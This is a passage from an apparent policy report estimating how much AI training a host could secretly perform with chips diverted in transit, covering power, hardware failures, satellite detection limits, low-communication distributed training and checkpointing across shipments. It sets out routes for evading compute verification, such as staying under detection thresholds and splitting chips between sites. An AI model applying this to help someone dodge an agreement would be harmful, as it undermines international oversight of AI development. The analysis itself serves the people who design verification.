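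A host could avoid much of this by rehearsing on similar hardware and bringing software that already works. H100s are also familiar by now, but a new type of chip can take months to get working well. Microsoft's *SIGMA* (2025) describes a cluster of more than 1,600 such chips that at first averaged 5.5 disruptions a day. Many jobs failed within 5 to 20 minutes, often before any computing had begun. After several months of work, effective utilization reached 94 per cent, 7.9 times the initial level, which implies that it started at about 12 per cent. A host that started at that level would have to return the chips long before it had fixed the problems.

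### Failures during the run

In most large training runs, all the chips work in step, so one failure stops everything until the operators replace the faulty machine and restart from the last saved copy of the model. Meta's Llama 3 training run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100s, about one every three hours, and hardware caused 78 per cent of them (*The Ghost in the Datacenter*, 2026). *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports a lower rate for a more recent Meta job on about 32,000 chips, with 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day.

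The table scales these rates to a cluster of 10,000 chips, along with the rates for Solar Open and Microsoft's new chips. For Meta's newer job, it assumes eight chips per server.

| Cluster | Interruptions or failures per day | At the same rate with 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 16,384 H100s | 7.8 | 4.7 |
| Meta's newer job, about 32,000 chips | 9.2 | 2.9 |
| Solar Open, 504 Blackwell chips | 0.3 | 6.1 |
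| Microsoft, just over 1,600 chips of a new type | 5.5 | 35 |

Three to six interruptions a day sounds bad, but an experienced operator loses little time to them. Meta's engineers kept Llama 3 training for more than 90 per cent of the 54 days, and the newer job ran for 95 to 97 per cent of the time. ByteDance managed 97 per cent over three months on 9,600 chips, nearly the size of the example. Restarts become a serious problem only at far larger scales. With 100,000 chips, Salpekar and colleagues expected a failure every 18 minutes and a recovery time of up to 10 minutes, which would leave only 44 per cent of the time for training. (They raised this to 80 per cent by letting the healthy groups of machines continue while one recovered.)

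Inexperienced operators can do much worse. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that when Meta trained an earlier model, OPT-175B, failures took up 56 per cent of the training time. It also cites hardware failure rates at IBM of 2 to 5 per cent a month, with many of the faults needing repair by the vendor. A secret host could hardly ask the vendor for repairs, but over two weeks it could leave the broken servers out of use. If it had power for only a fraction of the chips, it would have more than enough spares.

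A competent host should lose perhaps 5 to 10 per cent of its computing time to failures, which is less than the uncertainty in almost every other part of the estimate.

### The usable window

There is no published record of anyone installing, running, dismantling and delivering a cluster within two weeks, so the time available for computing is a matter of judgement. For a 14-day window, a plausible allowance is two days for driving to the site and then to the proper destination, two for unpacking and installation, one for testing, and one for shutting down and repacking. That leaves eight days for computing.

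A better-prepared host might save a day or two, and a host with faulty network equipment could lose the whole window. The six days are roughly fixed, so a three-day delivery leaves no time for computation unless the chips can run inside the vehicle. A 30-day voyage leaves about 24 days, and the 120-day consolidation period in the draft agreement leaves about 114.

### Five places to run the chips

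The table's power figures for vehicles are rough assumptions. Each yield is for H100s running at 8-bit precision and 50 per cent utilization, before subtracting losses from failures.

| Setting | Power for chips | Computing time | H100s running | Yield (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cargo aircraft | 100 kW | 12 hours | 77 | 3.3 × 10^21 |
| Lorry with a fitted-out container | 130 kW | 3 days | 100 | 2.6 × 10^22 |
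| Ship with fitted-out containers | 1 MW | 24 days | 770 | 1.6 × 10^24 |
| Ordinary warehouse, modest supply | 100 kW | 8 days | 77 | 5.3 × 10^22 |
| Ordinary warehouse, large supply | 1 MW | 8 days | 770 | 5.3 × 10^23 |
| Site prepared in advance | 13 MW | 8 days | 10,000 | 6.8 × 10^24 |

Aircraft are the least worrying. A large freighter generates a few hundred kilowatts of electricity and needs much of it to fly, so 100 kW for the cargo is a generous assumption. The flight also ends within a day. Cooling is harder because thin air removes less heat. Nvidia lowers the DGX H100's maximum operating temperature from 30 °C to 20 °C between 5,000 and 10,000 feet, and cabin pressure on a long flight often corresponds to an altitude in that range. Even on generous assumptions, the computation done in flight would be a third of the Monitored Threshold.

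An ordinary lorry full of crated servers can't run them either, but a purpose-built container can. Koopmanschap and Barten find that 100 H100s and their cooling fit inside a 12-metre container, which would need a generator and about 2,600 litres of diesel to run for three days. A parked container with a grid connection could run for longer and would reach 10^23 FLOP in about 12 days, but it would in effect be a small mobile data centre. Running all 10,000 chips would take 100 such containers, and linking them is a separate problem.

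Ships have more power and much more time. Container ships already supply electricity to refrigerated containers, and if each socket provides about 10 kW, it can run roughly one H100 server. A hundred sockets would support about 770 chips, and running them throughout a month-long voyage would exceed the Strict Threshold. But this would require a cooperative crew and containers that the host has fitted with cooling and network links before departure, because nobody can assemble a cluster in a sealed stack of containers at sea. Without this preparation, the chips could do almost no computation.

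A warehouse that needs electricity only for lighting and forklifts may have no more than 100 kW to spare. Koopmanschap and Barten list cold-storage warehouses among the buildings that use about 1 MW, so 1 MW is a reasonable upper estimate for a warehouse that nobody has adapted for computing.

### One megawatt for eight days

A host with 1 MW of power and all 10,000 H100s can run about 770 of them (1,000 kW ÷ 1.3 kW), leaving more than 9,200 in their crates. Over eight days, the running chips would use 192 MWh and perform 5.3 × 10^23 FLOP, or 5.0 × 10^23 if failures took up 5 per cent of the time. Either figure is about 4 per cent of the nominal 1.2 × 10^25.

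Most of the reduction comes from the smaller power supply. Cutting the supply from 13 MW to 1 MW divides the yield by 13, while cutting the time from 14 days to 8 divides it by only 1.75. A verifier trying to limit the yield would therefore gain more from knowing how much electricity was available along the route than from shortening the journey by a few days.

The result is about half the Strict Threshold but five times the post-training limit. In eight days, a host can reach 10^23 FLOP with 146 chips and 190 kW, which many commercial buildings could support. Reaching 10^24 FLOP in the same time takes about 1,460 chips and 1.9 MW, or 1.4 MW if the servers draw only the 0.97 kW per chip that Newkirk and colleagues measured.

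One megawatt supports 400 of the newer Rubin chips, which would perform 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP in eight days, more than twice the Strict Threshold. They would fill fewer than six racks but need liquid cooling, so the host could use a modest site with the right plumbing but not an unadapted warehouse.

### A site prepared in advance

The 1 MW limit applies only to a host that must use a building as it is. If the host has already found a site with 13 MW of power, cooling, racks, switches and tested software, all 10,000 H100s could run for eight days and perform 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP. This is 57 per cent of the nominal figure and nearly seven times the Strict Threshold.

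Further delays wouldn't change the conclusion. The full load needs only 28 hours to reach 10^24 FLOP, so the host could still reach that total after losing more than 12 of the 14 days to transport, installation and faults.

Whether preparation is realistic depends on the host. A haulier or warehouse company would struggle to explain 13 MW of electrical equipment and might need years to recover the cost. A government could build the site months before the shipment and reuse it for later ones. It might not have to build anything, since a conventional data centre with an empty hall already has much of the power and cooling needed. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably an undercount because it misses some corporate and Chinese sites.

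Power and set-up time therefore limit a state far less if it has a year to prepare than if it acts without planning.

### Could anyone find the site?

Koopmanschap and Barten's limit for reliable satellite detection is 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100s, and it applies to sites that nobody has tried to hide. Cooling is the main clue. A 10 MW data centre fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large water chillers. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones.

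Below that size, facilities are much harder to detect. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, or about 1 MW, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital, hotel or supermarket, and the electricity use is similar to a cold store's. At 100 H100-equivalents, nothing visible from outside distinguishes the facility. The 10 MW figure comes from a test in which an image classifier found every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below it, the largest of which was 3.2 MW. Four misses are thin evidence, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold depends on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

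A larger facility could go undetected if its host generated its own electricity to stay out of the utility's records, or hid the cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody could then rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

H100s can pass the Strict Threshold in eight days with about 2 MW, but satellites can reliably detect sites only at around 10 MW. A 5 MW site would yield 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP in that time and might look like any other medium-sized industrial building. The gap is wider for new chips, because 10,000 H100-equivalents need 10 MW only if they are H100s. The 16 Vera Rubin racks that match 10,000 H100s at 8 bits need only 2.9 MW.

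Temporary use is hard to detect from heat and unusual power consumption, because they last only a week or so and may fall between two satellite passes or go unnoticed in a monthly electricity bill. The cooling plant and electrical equipment are easier to find because they stand there for months before and after. If the host borrows space in a known data centre, however, finding the building doesn't help, because the analyst needs to know what is inside it that week. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips rather than relying on the discovery of secret data centres, partly because covert sites may be hard to detect. For chips in transit, the verifier has the advantage of knowing which ones to watch and when they left.

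## Training over weak or scattered network connections

Electricity determines how many chips a diverting host can run, but to train one model those chips must also exchange large amounts of data. Data centres have fast, dedicated networks for this. Containers on separate lorries have at best an internet connection, and servers set up in a hurry in a warehouse may have only ordinary Ethernet. The yields calculated so far must therefore be reduced further for training on scattered or poorly connected chips, but not for running an existing model, which needs very little traffic between servers.

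### Why chips exchange updates

In a large training run, the developer copies the model onto many groups of chips and gives each group different data. At every step, each group computes a gradient, a list of numbers showing how to change each parameter to reduce the model's errors. The groups exchange and average their gradients, then make the same change to every copy. Without this exchange, each group would end up with its own model, trained on only a fraction of the data.

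A gradient has one number per parameter, so it is as large as the model. For a model with 40 billion parameters, close to the largest that one eight-chip H100 server has the memory to train, the gradient is 80 GB at 2 bytes per number. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the 770 H100s that 1 MW can power would finish a step of 4 million tokens in about 1.3 seconds. The table shows how long one server would then need to send its gradient.

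| Connection | Time to send 80 GB |
|---|---|
| Eight data-centre links of 400 Gbit/s, one per chip | 0.2 seconds |
| One Ethernet link of 100 Gbit/s | 6.4 seconds |
| Internet, 1 Gbit/s | 11 minutes |
| Internet, 100 Mbit/s | 1.8 hours |

With one 100 Gbit/s link per server, conventional training would leave the chips idle more than 80 per cent of the time, even if they were all in the same hall. Over the internet, it would be unworkable. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) reports heavy traffic even on a small system, with an average of 2 to 3 GB per second between two servers with only two older A100 chips each.

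### Training with fewer exchanges

Google DeepMind researchers introduced a way round this in 2023 called DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication". It works in rounds, which Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, set out in detail:

1. Every group starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each group trains its copy alone for a fixed number of steps, such as 30 or 500, on its own share of the data.
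3. Each group compares its new parameters with the ones it started from. The difference is its update.
4. The groups exchange their updates, often in compressed form, and average them.
5. An "outer" optimization step applies the average to the shared model, usually with some momentum from earlier rounds. Every group copies the result and starts again.

Exchanging updates every 30 steps instead of every step cuts traffic about 30-fold. Sarbakysh and Moskvin exchanged updates every 500 steps, which reduced total traffic from over 10 TB to about 100 GB.

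The groups' models drift apart while they train separately, and averaging them gives a worse model than training a single one on all the data. Drift usually increases with the number of groups. Charles and colleagues measured the effect by comparing the loss, a score for how badly a model predicts text, with that of conventional training. With eight groups, the loss was 3.9 per cent higher for a model of 35 million parameters but only 1.1 per cent higher for one of 2.4 billion. With two groups, the larger model did slightly better than its conventionally trained equivalent.

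Loss falls slowly as computation grows. In the same experiments, conventional training needed 3.4 times as much computation to lower the loss by 5.4 per cent. At that rate, making up the 1.1 per cent difference takes about a quarter more computation, which is an efficiency of about 0.8. *INTELLECT-1 Release* gives a similar figure for a 2024 experiment by the company Prime Intellect. Four groups that exchanged updates every 125 steps needed 20 per cent more computation than a single cluster to train a 1.1-billion-parameter model equally well.

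### What large tests have achieved

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes what was then the largest training run over the internet. Anyone could join with a group of at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which belong to the Blackwell generation. Up to 20 groups contributed at a time, with an average of 16.9. Together they trained a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens, using about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly half the Strict Threshold.

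Each group trained for 20 minutes (30 steps) and then sent only 64 of every 4,096 values in its update, rounded to 2 bits each, which compressed the update more than 146-fold. It kept what it didn't send and added most of it to the next update. Exchanging updates took 70 seconds per round, so the chips were computing 94.5 per cent of the time. The figure for INTELLECT-1, an earlier 10-billion-parameter model, was 82 per cent.

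The reported connection speeds are hard to reconcile with those 70 seconds. Lidin and colleagues give limits of 110 Mbit/s for uploads and 500 Mbit/s for downloads, but a compressed update is about 2 GB and would take 145 seconds to upload at that limit. The numbers would roughly fit if each of a group's eight chips had its own connection at those speeds. If so, Covenant-72B is better evidence about sites with gigabit connections than about sites with household connections.

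On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the model scored 67.1 per cent, against 65.6 for Llama 2 70B, a model of similar size that Meta trained on nearly twice as many tokens in a conventional cluster. The model did worse than Llama 2 70B on some other tests. The two models used different data and methods, so the comparison can't isolate the slow network's effect on performance. *ImportAI 449* describes the model as standard for 2023 or 2024.

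The batch sizes and round lengths imply that the run took about 80 days. By the chip-day rule, the same chips could have performed about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP in that time, almost five times what they did. Waiting for updates explains little of the shortfall, so most of it must come from lower utilization or precision within each group.

In ordinary DiLoCo, every group has to wait for the slowest one. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a paper by Google researchers, describes a central program that instead collects updates from whichever groups are ready and returns the new parameters while the groups keep training. The program gives more weight to groups that have processed more data. The system divides the model into 24 pieces and exchanges one at each step, which avoids peaks in traffic. A group that fails can rejoin later.

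*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters trained across eight groups of chips performed about as well as conventionally trained ones. The 9-billion-parameter model averaged 68.0 on text tests and 55.3 on image tests, compared with 67.8 and 56.2 for the conventional version. Quality fell slightly with 16 groups. The paper also reports training a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over connections of 2 to 5 Gbit/s, more than 20 times faster than conventional methods could over the same distance. In a simulation with eight data centres, the bandwidth needed to keep the chips busy fell from 198 to 0.84 Gbit/s.

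All these methods require each group to have enough memory for a whole copy of the model. The alternative is to split one copy between sites, which must then pass intermediate results back and forth at every step. Cruz's *Orion-100B* reports a trial in which 48 single A100 chips in five data centres trained three copies of a 100-billion-parameter model, with each copy spread over 16 chips. Compression shrank the intermediate results 64-fold. While training, the chips ran at about 65 per cent of the speed they would have reached side by side, and they trained for 82 per cent of the time, so the overall speed was a little over half. The trial stopped after about two days and 1.1 billion tokens, far too few to show whether the method produces a good model.

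### A simulation of scattered chips

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) is the most direct study of hidden, scattered training. Rahman built a simulator to estimate what a developer could train using only groups of chips too small for the draft agreement to cover. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which also produced that agreement.

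Each group, or node, has at most 16 H100-equivalents, and the nodes communicate over ordinary internet connections of 100 Mbit/s with a delay of 100 milliseconds. A run can last up to 740 days. Rahman estimates that a developer who needed more time than that would do better to start later with improved chips and methods, even if the agreement had slowed progress considerably.

The simulator multiplies the FLOP the chips perform by an efficiency, η, to get the amount of computation in a single cluster that would be worth as much:

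η = η_H × η_comp × η_rep × η_act

- **η_H** is the loss from training alone for H steps between exchanges, and equals 1 − α log₁₀ H. For a model with 250 billion parameters, α is about 0.05, so 50 steps give 0.91.
- **η_comp** is the loss from compressing updates. Rahman uses 0.99 for 150-fold compression, based on Covenant-72B.
- **η_rep** is the loss from averaging groups that have drifted apart. It ranges from 0.15 to 0.90 and is usually the largest loss. It gets worse with more groups and better with larger models.
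- **η_act** applies only when nodes share one copy of the model, and covers the loss from compressing what they pass to each other.

Small nodes can hold only small models, but a developer with a lot of computation would do better to train a larger model than to train a small one on more data. The last column of the table includes a separate penalty for this memory limit.

| Nodes | H100-equivalents | Model parameters | Efficiency (η) | Equivalent FLOP in one cluster | After memory penalty |
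|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 91 billion | 0.80 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 7 | 112 | 160 billion | 0.60 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 34 | 544 | 160 billion | 0.37 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 101 | 1,616 | 160 billion | 0.26 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 7.8 × 10^24 |
| 625 | 9,850 | 250 billion | 0.15 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 4,706 | 75,300 | 180 billion | 0.39 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 2.1 × 10^25 |

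Two nodes are enough to pass the Strict Threshold, and 625 match the computation used to train Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest models with public parameters. Efficiency rises again in the last row because pairs of nodes share a copy of the model and exchange updates every three steps instead of every 19, but the memory penalty then takes away most of the benefit.

Bandwidth matters a great deal, mainly because a faster connection lets the groups exchange updates before their copies of the model have drifted far apart. To reach the equivalent of 10^25 FLOP, the simulated developer needs more than 3,000 nodes at 10 Mbit/s, 168 at 30 Mbit/s (efficiency 0.15), 34 at 100 Mbit/s, and 16 at 1 Gbit/s (efficiency 0.82). Delay makes almost no difference, because sending an update takes far longer than the signal takes to travel.

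Most of these results are extrapolations. Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 groups, then extended them to models 10 to 300 times larger and up to 250 times as many groups. Covenant-72B offers some support at a larger scale, but it used at most 20 groups and less than 10^24 FLOP. The figures for two and seven nodes are within the tested range for groups but not for model size, and the 0.15 for 625 nodes is an unchecked projection. Rahman considers the extrapolations mostly pessimistic, but the simulator doesn't account for nodes reporting late or the developer running out of fresh data.

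Training across scattered nodes would already break the draft agreement, which treats chips as one cluster if they are "networked to perform workloads together", but this would be hard to prove if each node were small enough to be legal by itself. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) therefore proposes that the agreement also cover any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. This would cover nodes built from older chips with a lot of memory for their speed, such as the 50 A100s in each of Rahman's 625 nodes.

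### From two years to eight days

Rahman's developer has a few chips and two years, while a diverting host has many chips and about eight days of computing time. Reaching a given total in eight days instead of 740 takes 92 times as many chips. If the chips stayed in nodes of 16, the two nodes that reach 10^24 FLOP would become about 185, and efficiency would fall from 0.80 to around 0.2, so the host would need still more nodes to make up the loss. With all 10,000 H100s from the example divided into 625 nodes of 16, efficiency would be about 0.15, and the chips would do the equivalent of 6.8 × 10^24 × 0.15, or about 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP, which is right at the Strict Threshold.

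But a host has no reason to keep the groups that small, because chips in transit are already out of sight and thousands may travel together. The 16-chip limit matters to a developer hiding chips for years. Interpolating between Rahman's results for 7 and 34 nodes gives an efficiency of about 0.54 for ten groups of 1,000 chips. Larger groups can also hold larger models. By the simulator's memory figures, 100 H100s could train a model of more than 500 billion parameters, so the memory penalty would hardly matter.

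The short window allows few rounds of averaging, a disadvantage the simulator probably doesn't account for. At Covenant-72B's pace of one round every 21 minutes, eight days allow about 540 rounds, compared with roughly 5,500 in the actual run. Rahman's efficiency factors don't depend on how long a run lasts, so they may overstate the efficiency of a run that averages its groups only a few hundred times. A host with fast connections could use shorter rounds, but one relying on 100 Mbit/s couldn't shorten them much.

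### Discounts for a hall, warehouses and vehicles

In **one connected hall** with data-centre switches and cables, the discount is close to zero because the assumed 50 per cent utilization already allows for some waiting. A factor of 0.9 to 1.0 accounts for a network built in a hurry. If the hall has only ordinary Ethernet, the host would have to use larger batches, compress the updates or exchange them less often, so the warehouse range is a better guide.

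For **several warehouses** (two to ten), a factor of 0.5 to 0.9 is reasonable. The experiments with four and eight groups imply about 0.8, and the Google team found almost no loss with eight. Rahman's simulation suggests a little over 0.5 for ten groups on slow connections. Warehouses with dedicated fibre between them could do better. *Multicluster training* describes how Google trains single models across several data centres while still synchronizing at every step. With two equal warehouses, the factor shouldn't fall below 0.5, since the host could use one and ignore the other.

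**Many vehicles** would be much less efficient. A hundred lorries with 100 H100s each would have an efficiency of about 0.26 if each had a steady 100 Mbit/s connection, which moving vehicles rarely have. Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* that in standard DiLoCo the slowest link holds up every group and a single failed link can abort an exchange. They replace some of the averaging across all groups with averaging between pairs, but they tested this only on models of up to about a billion parameters. Decoupled DiLoCo also copes with groups that drop out, though the Google team's long-distance test used gigabit connections. An efficiency of 0.1 to 0.3 seems fair, though the true figure could be lower. If the containers are all on one ship, the host can link them by cable before departure and treat them as a hall.

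The table applies these factors to H100s running at 8-bit precision and 50 per cent utilization.

| Case | Example | FLOP before discount | Factor | Equivalent FLOP in one cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One connected hall | 10,000 chips at a prepared site for 8 days | 6.8 × 10^24 | 0.9–1.0 | 6.2–6.8 × 10^24 |
| Several warehouses | Ten with 770 chips and 1 MW each for 8 days | 5.3 × 10^24 | 0.5–0.9 | 2.6–4.7 × 10^24 |
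| Many vehicles | 100 lorries with 100 chips each for 3 days | 2.6 × 10^24 | 0.1–0.3 | 2.6–7.7 × 10^23 |

The discounted figures measure how much useful training the host gets. An agreement that counts every operation performed, as the draft does, would count the undiscounted amount.

Splitting the chips between buildings lets the host do more computation, because the extra electricity more than makes up for the lost efficiency. One warehouse with 1 MW gets about halfway to the Strict Threshold in eight days, but three of them, linked at an efficiency of 0.8, would exceed it by doing the equivalent of 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A verifier therefore can't rely on one building's power supply to keep a large shipment below the threshold unless it knows that the chips stayed together.

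## What training could be completed

With 1 MW of power, a diverting host gets about 5 × 10^23 FLOP from the example shipment in eight days, and with a prepared site it gets about 7 × 10^24. The training it can complete with that computation depends mainly on its starting point. The host has to supply all the computation itself to train a new model from scratch, but if it starts from someone else's published model or its own unfinished run, it only has to supply the additional computation.

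### Training a new model

With a fixed amount of computation, a developer can train a larger model only by using less data. Under a rule of thumb called Chinchilla scaling, training uses computation most efficiently at about 20 tokens per parameter. Since each token takes roughly six operations per parameter, training a model with N parameters this way takes about 6 × N × 20N, or 120N², operations. The table applies this formula to four yields.

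| FLOP | H100 chip-days | Parameters | Tokens of data | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 117 | 9 billion | 180 billion | 1/30 of GPT-3 |
| 10^23 | 1,170 | 29 billion | 580 billion | 1/3 of GPT-3 |
| 10^24 | 11,700 | 91 billion | 1.8 trillion | Slightly more than Llama 2 70B |
| 10^25 | 117,000 | 290 billion | 5.8 trillion | Half of GPT-4 |

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train (6 × 175 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens). By the same method, Meta's Llama 2 70B took 8.4 × 10^23. Developers often train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) estimate that leading models exceed this ratio by up to 100-fold.

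The next table compares the yields with the computation used to train newer models. Rahman gives the totals that DeepSeek and Meta reported for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, and outside estimates for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Scher and colleagues give the figures for DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, a model whose parameters OpenAI has published. xAI's Grok 4 had the largest training run known to Epoch AI.

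| Model | Training FLOP | H100 chip-days | Time on 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 39,000 | 3.9 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 4 × 10^24 | 47,000 | 4.7 days |
| gpt-oss-120B | about 5 × 10^24 | 58,000 | 5.8 days |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 (estimate) | 246,000 | 25 days |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 444,000 | 44 days |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10^25 (estimate) | 772,000 | 77 days |
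| Most Claude models of 2026 | up to 10^26 | up to 1.17 million | up to 117 days |
| Grok 4 | about 5 × 10^26 | 5.8 million | 1.6 years |

The most recent figure, for Claude, comes from *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), which relays a statement by Anthropic that its 2026 models mostly used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including reinforcement learning, and in many cases considerably less. A reply to the post points out that this doesn't rule out a higher figure for Anthropic's largest models.

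Ten thousand H100s at a prepared site could therefore perform about twice as much computation in eight days as training DeepSeek-V3 required. That would be a third of GPT-4's total, a tenth of GPT-5's and just over 1 per cent of Grok 4's. Over the same eight days, 10,000 Rubin chips with 25 MW of power would perform 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, close to the estimate for GPT-5.

These times assume 50 per cent utilization at 8-bit precision, and a real run may achieve much less. DeepSeek, a team known for its efficiency, reported that training V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours, or 116,000 chip-days, which is three times the figure in the table. It used the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market that has slower links between chips but performs 8-bit arithmetic at the same speed. At DeepSeek's actual pace, the prepared site would perform about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP in eight days. That is two thirds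 of the computation needed to train DeepSeek-V3, but still more than twice the Strict Threshold.

A new model also needs a training recipe that works on the first attempt. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, who considers extensive experiments essential before a developer commits to a long and costly run. A host with eight days has no time for them, but it could run small trials beforehand on the 16 chips that the draft agreement lets anyone keep, or copy a published recipe. Patel and Han found a new open recipe and a new public training dataset for every year from 2019 to 2025.

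A host limited to 1 MW could train only a much weaker model. It could perform 5.3 × 10^23 FLOP, slightly more than the 4.8 × 10^23 used to train Covenant-72B, whose abilities were ordinary for 2023 or 2024. Anyone can download better models, so the host would have little reason to take the risk of training a general-purpose model like this. It would do better to improve an existing model.

### Further training of an existing model

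Fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of the output its developer wants, takes less computation than any other way of changing a model. For a 70-billion-parameter model and a billion tokens of examples, it takes 6 × 70 billion × 1 billion, or 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP, which is about five chip-days. Ten billion tokens would take 49 chip-days, less than half the Monitored Threshold. Sixteen H100s could finish that in about three days, so chips in transit add little to what a host could do with chips it may legally keep.

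Distillation trains a weaker model to imitate a stronger model's answers. It takes about the same amount of compute once those answers exist, but producing them requires running the stronger model. Although distillation is quick, Microsoft AI (2026) chose not to rely on it for its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1, on the grounds that imitated intelligence is harder to steer. The weaker model also has difficulty surpassing the stronger one, so distillation is better for copying abilities than for extending them.

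Reinforcement learning can extend a trained model's abilities. The model attempts many problems, such as mathematical questions or programming tasks, and a program scores each attempt. Training makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. Much of the computation goes into generating the attempts, which requires less communication between servers than ordinary training does. Rahman considers both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning easier to distribute across separate sites than pretraining, the initial training, so a host with a poor network would lose less of its useful computation.

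DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, is an older example of how little computation post-training can require. DeepSeek made it by applying reinforcement learning and some fine-tuning to V3. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that post-training accounted for about 20 per cent of R1's computation. That fits the table, where the totals for the two models differ by 7 × 10^23 FLOP.

The true amount was probably smaller. DeepSeek later reported using about 147,000 H800 chip-hours for R1 and an experimental predecessor, a twentieth of what V3 took. If the chips ran as efficiently as they had on V3, they performed about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP, which is above the draft's post-training limit of 10^23.

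For a diverting host, chip time matters more than the exact FLOP. DeepSeek used 147,000 chip-hours, or 6,125 chip-days, to turn V3 into R1, one of the best reasoning models of early 2025. A host with 1 MW could run 770 H100s for eight days, which provides 6,160 chip-days. That is enough to repeat DeepSeek's work, although the same host could train only a mediocre new model. The host would need DeepSeek's skill and prepared problems, and it would have no time for failed attempts. Because R1 is public, however, a host would start from R1 or a newer model and train it further.

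Developers have since put much more into this stage. Microsoft AI designed its reinforcement learning to keep improving MAI-Thinking-1 over many thousands of steps. Performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount of training, so each tenfold increase added about the same improvement. On such a curve, a host that could run only a tenth of a leading developer's reinforcement learning would miss only the improvement from the last tenfold increase.

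OpenAI's record also supports this. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and infers that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from post-training and reasoning. The main exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model.

No leading developer appears to have published how it divided a 2026 model's computation between pretraining and reinforcement learning. If a model used 10^26 FLOP and a fifth of that went to reinforcement learning, that stage took 2 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly 30 to 120 times as much as R1's reinforcement learning. On H100s it would need 234,000 chip-days, nearly three times what the prepared site provides. A modest site could therefore run hidden reinforcement learning on the scale of early 2025, but the scale of 2026 would take several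 large shipments or newer chips.

Further training of existing models poses a problem for any limit on total FLOP, because a host that downloads DeepSeek-V3 starts with a model that has already had 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP of training. Erben and colleagues, writing about the European Union's threshold, ask when a modified model becomes a new one that regulators should assess again. The draft by Scher and colleagues sets a separate, lower limit for post-training, which avoids the question. But efficient reinforcement learning can achieve a good deal with an amount of compute near that limit.

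### Continuing a run across shipments

A checkpoint is a saved copy from which developers resume a training run after a failure. It contains the model's parameters, the running averages that the training program uses to adjust them, and a record of which data the model has already seen. Training can continue from the same point even after a two-month pause, so computation done on separate shipments of chips can contribute to a single run.

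Suppose a host handles ten shipments of 1,000 H100s and gets five usable days from each:

- 10 × 1,000 chips × 5 days = 50,000 chip-days
- 50,000 chip-days × 8.55 × 10^19 FLOP = 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This total is more than training DeepSeek-V3 took and over four times the Strict Threshold of 10^24 FLOP. Each shipment yields 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP, less than half the threshold, so the run would pass it during the third shipment. At the pace DeepSeek actually achieved with V3, the total would be about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is still more than the draft allows.

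The host could run ten shipments of 1,000 H100s one after another at a single modest site, which would need 1.3 MW, whereas running all 10,000 chips at once would take 13 MW. Each shipment would continue training the same copy of the model. This would avoid most of the computation lost when a run is spread over several sites and their diverging copies are averaged.

Storage is hardly a constraint, because a checkpoint and the training data would both fit on a single large hard drive. A checkpoint takes about 14 bytes per parameter, or about 1.3 TB for a 91-billion-parameter model, which takes three hours to send over a 1 Gbit/s connection. The 1.8 trillion tokens of training data would occupy about 7 TB.

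The supply of data would not tightly limit training at this scale either. Public collections now draw on scrapes of the whole internet, and a run of 4 × 10^24 FLOP needs fewer than 4 trillion tokens. Reinforcement learning depends more on suitable problems whose answers a program can check, and the host would have to collect or write these in advance.

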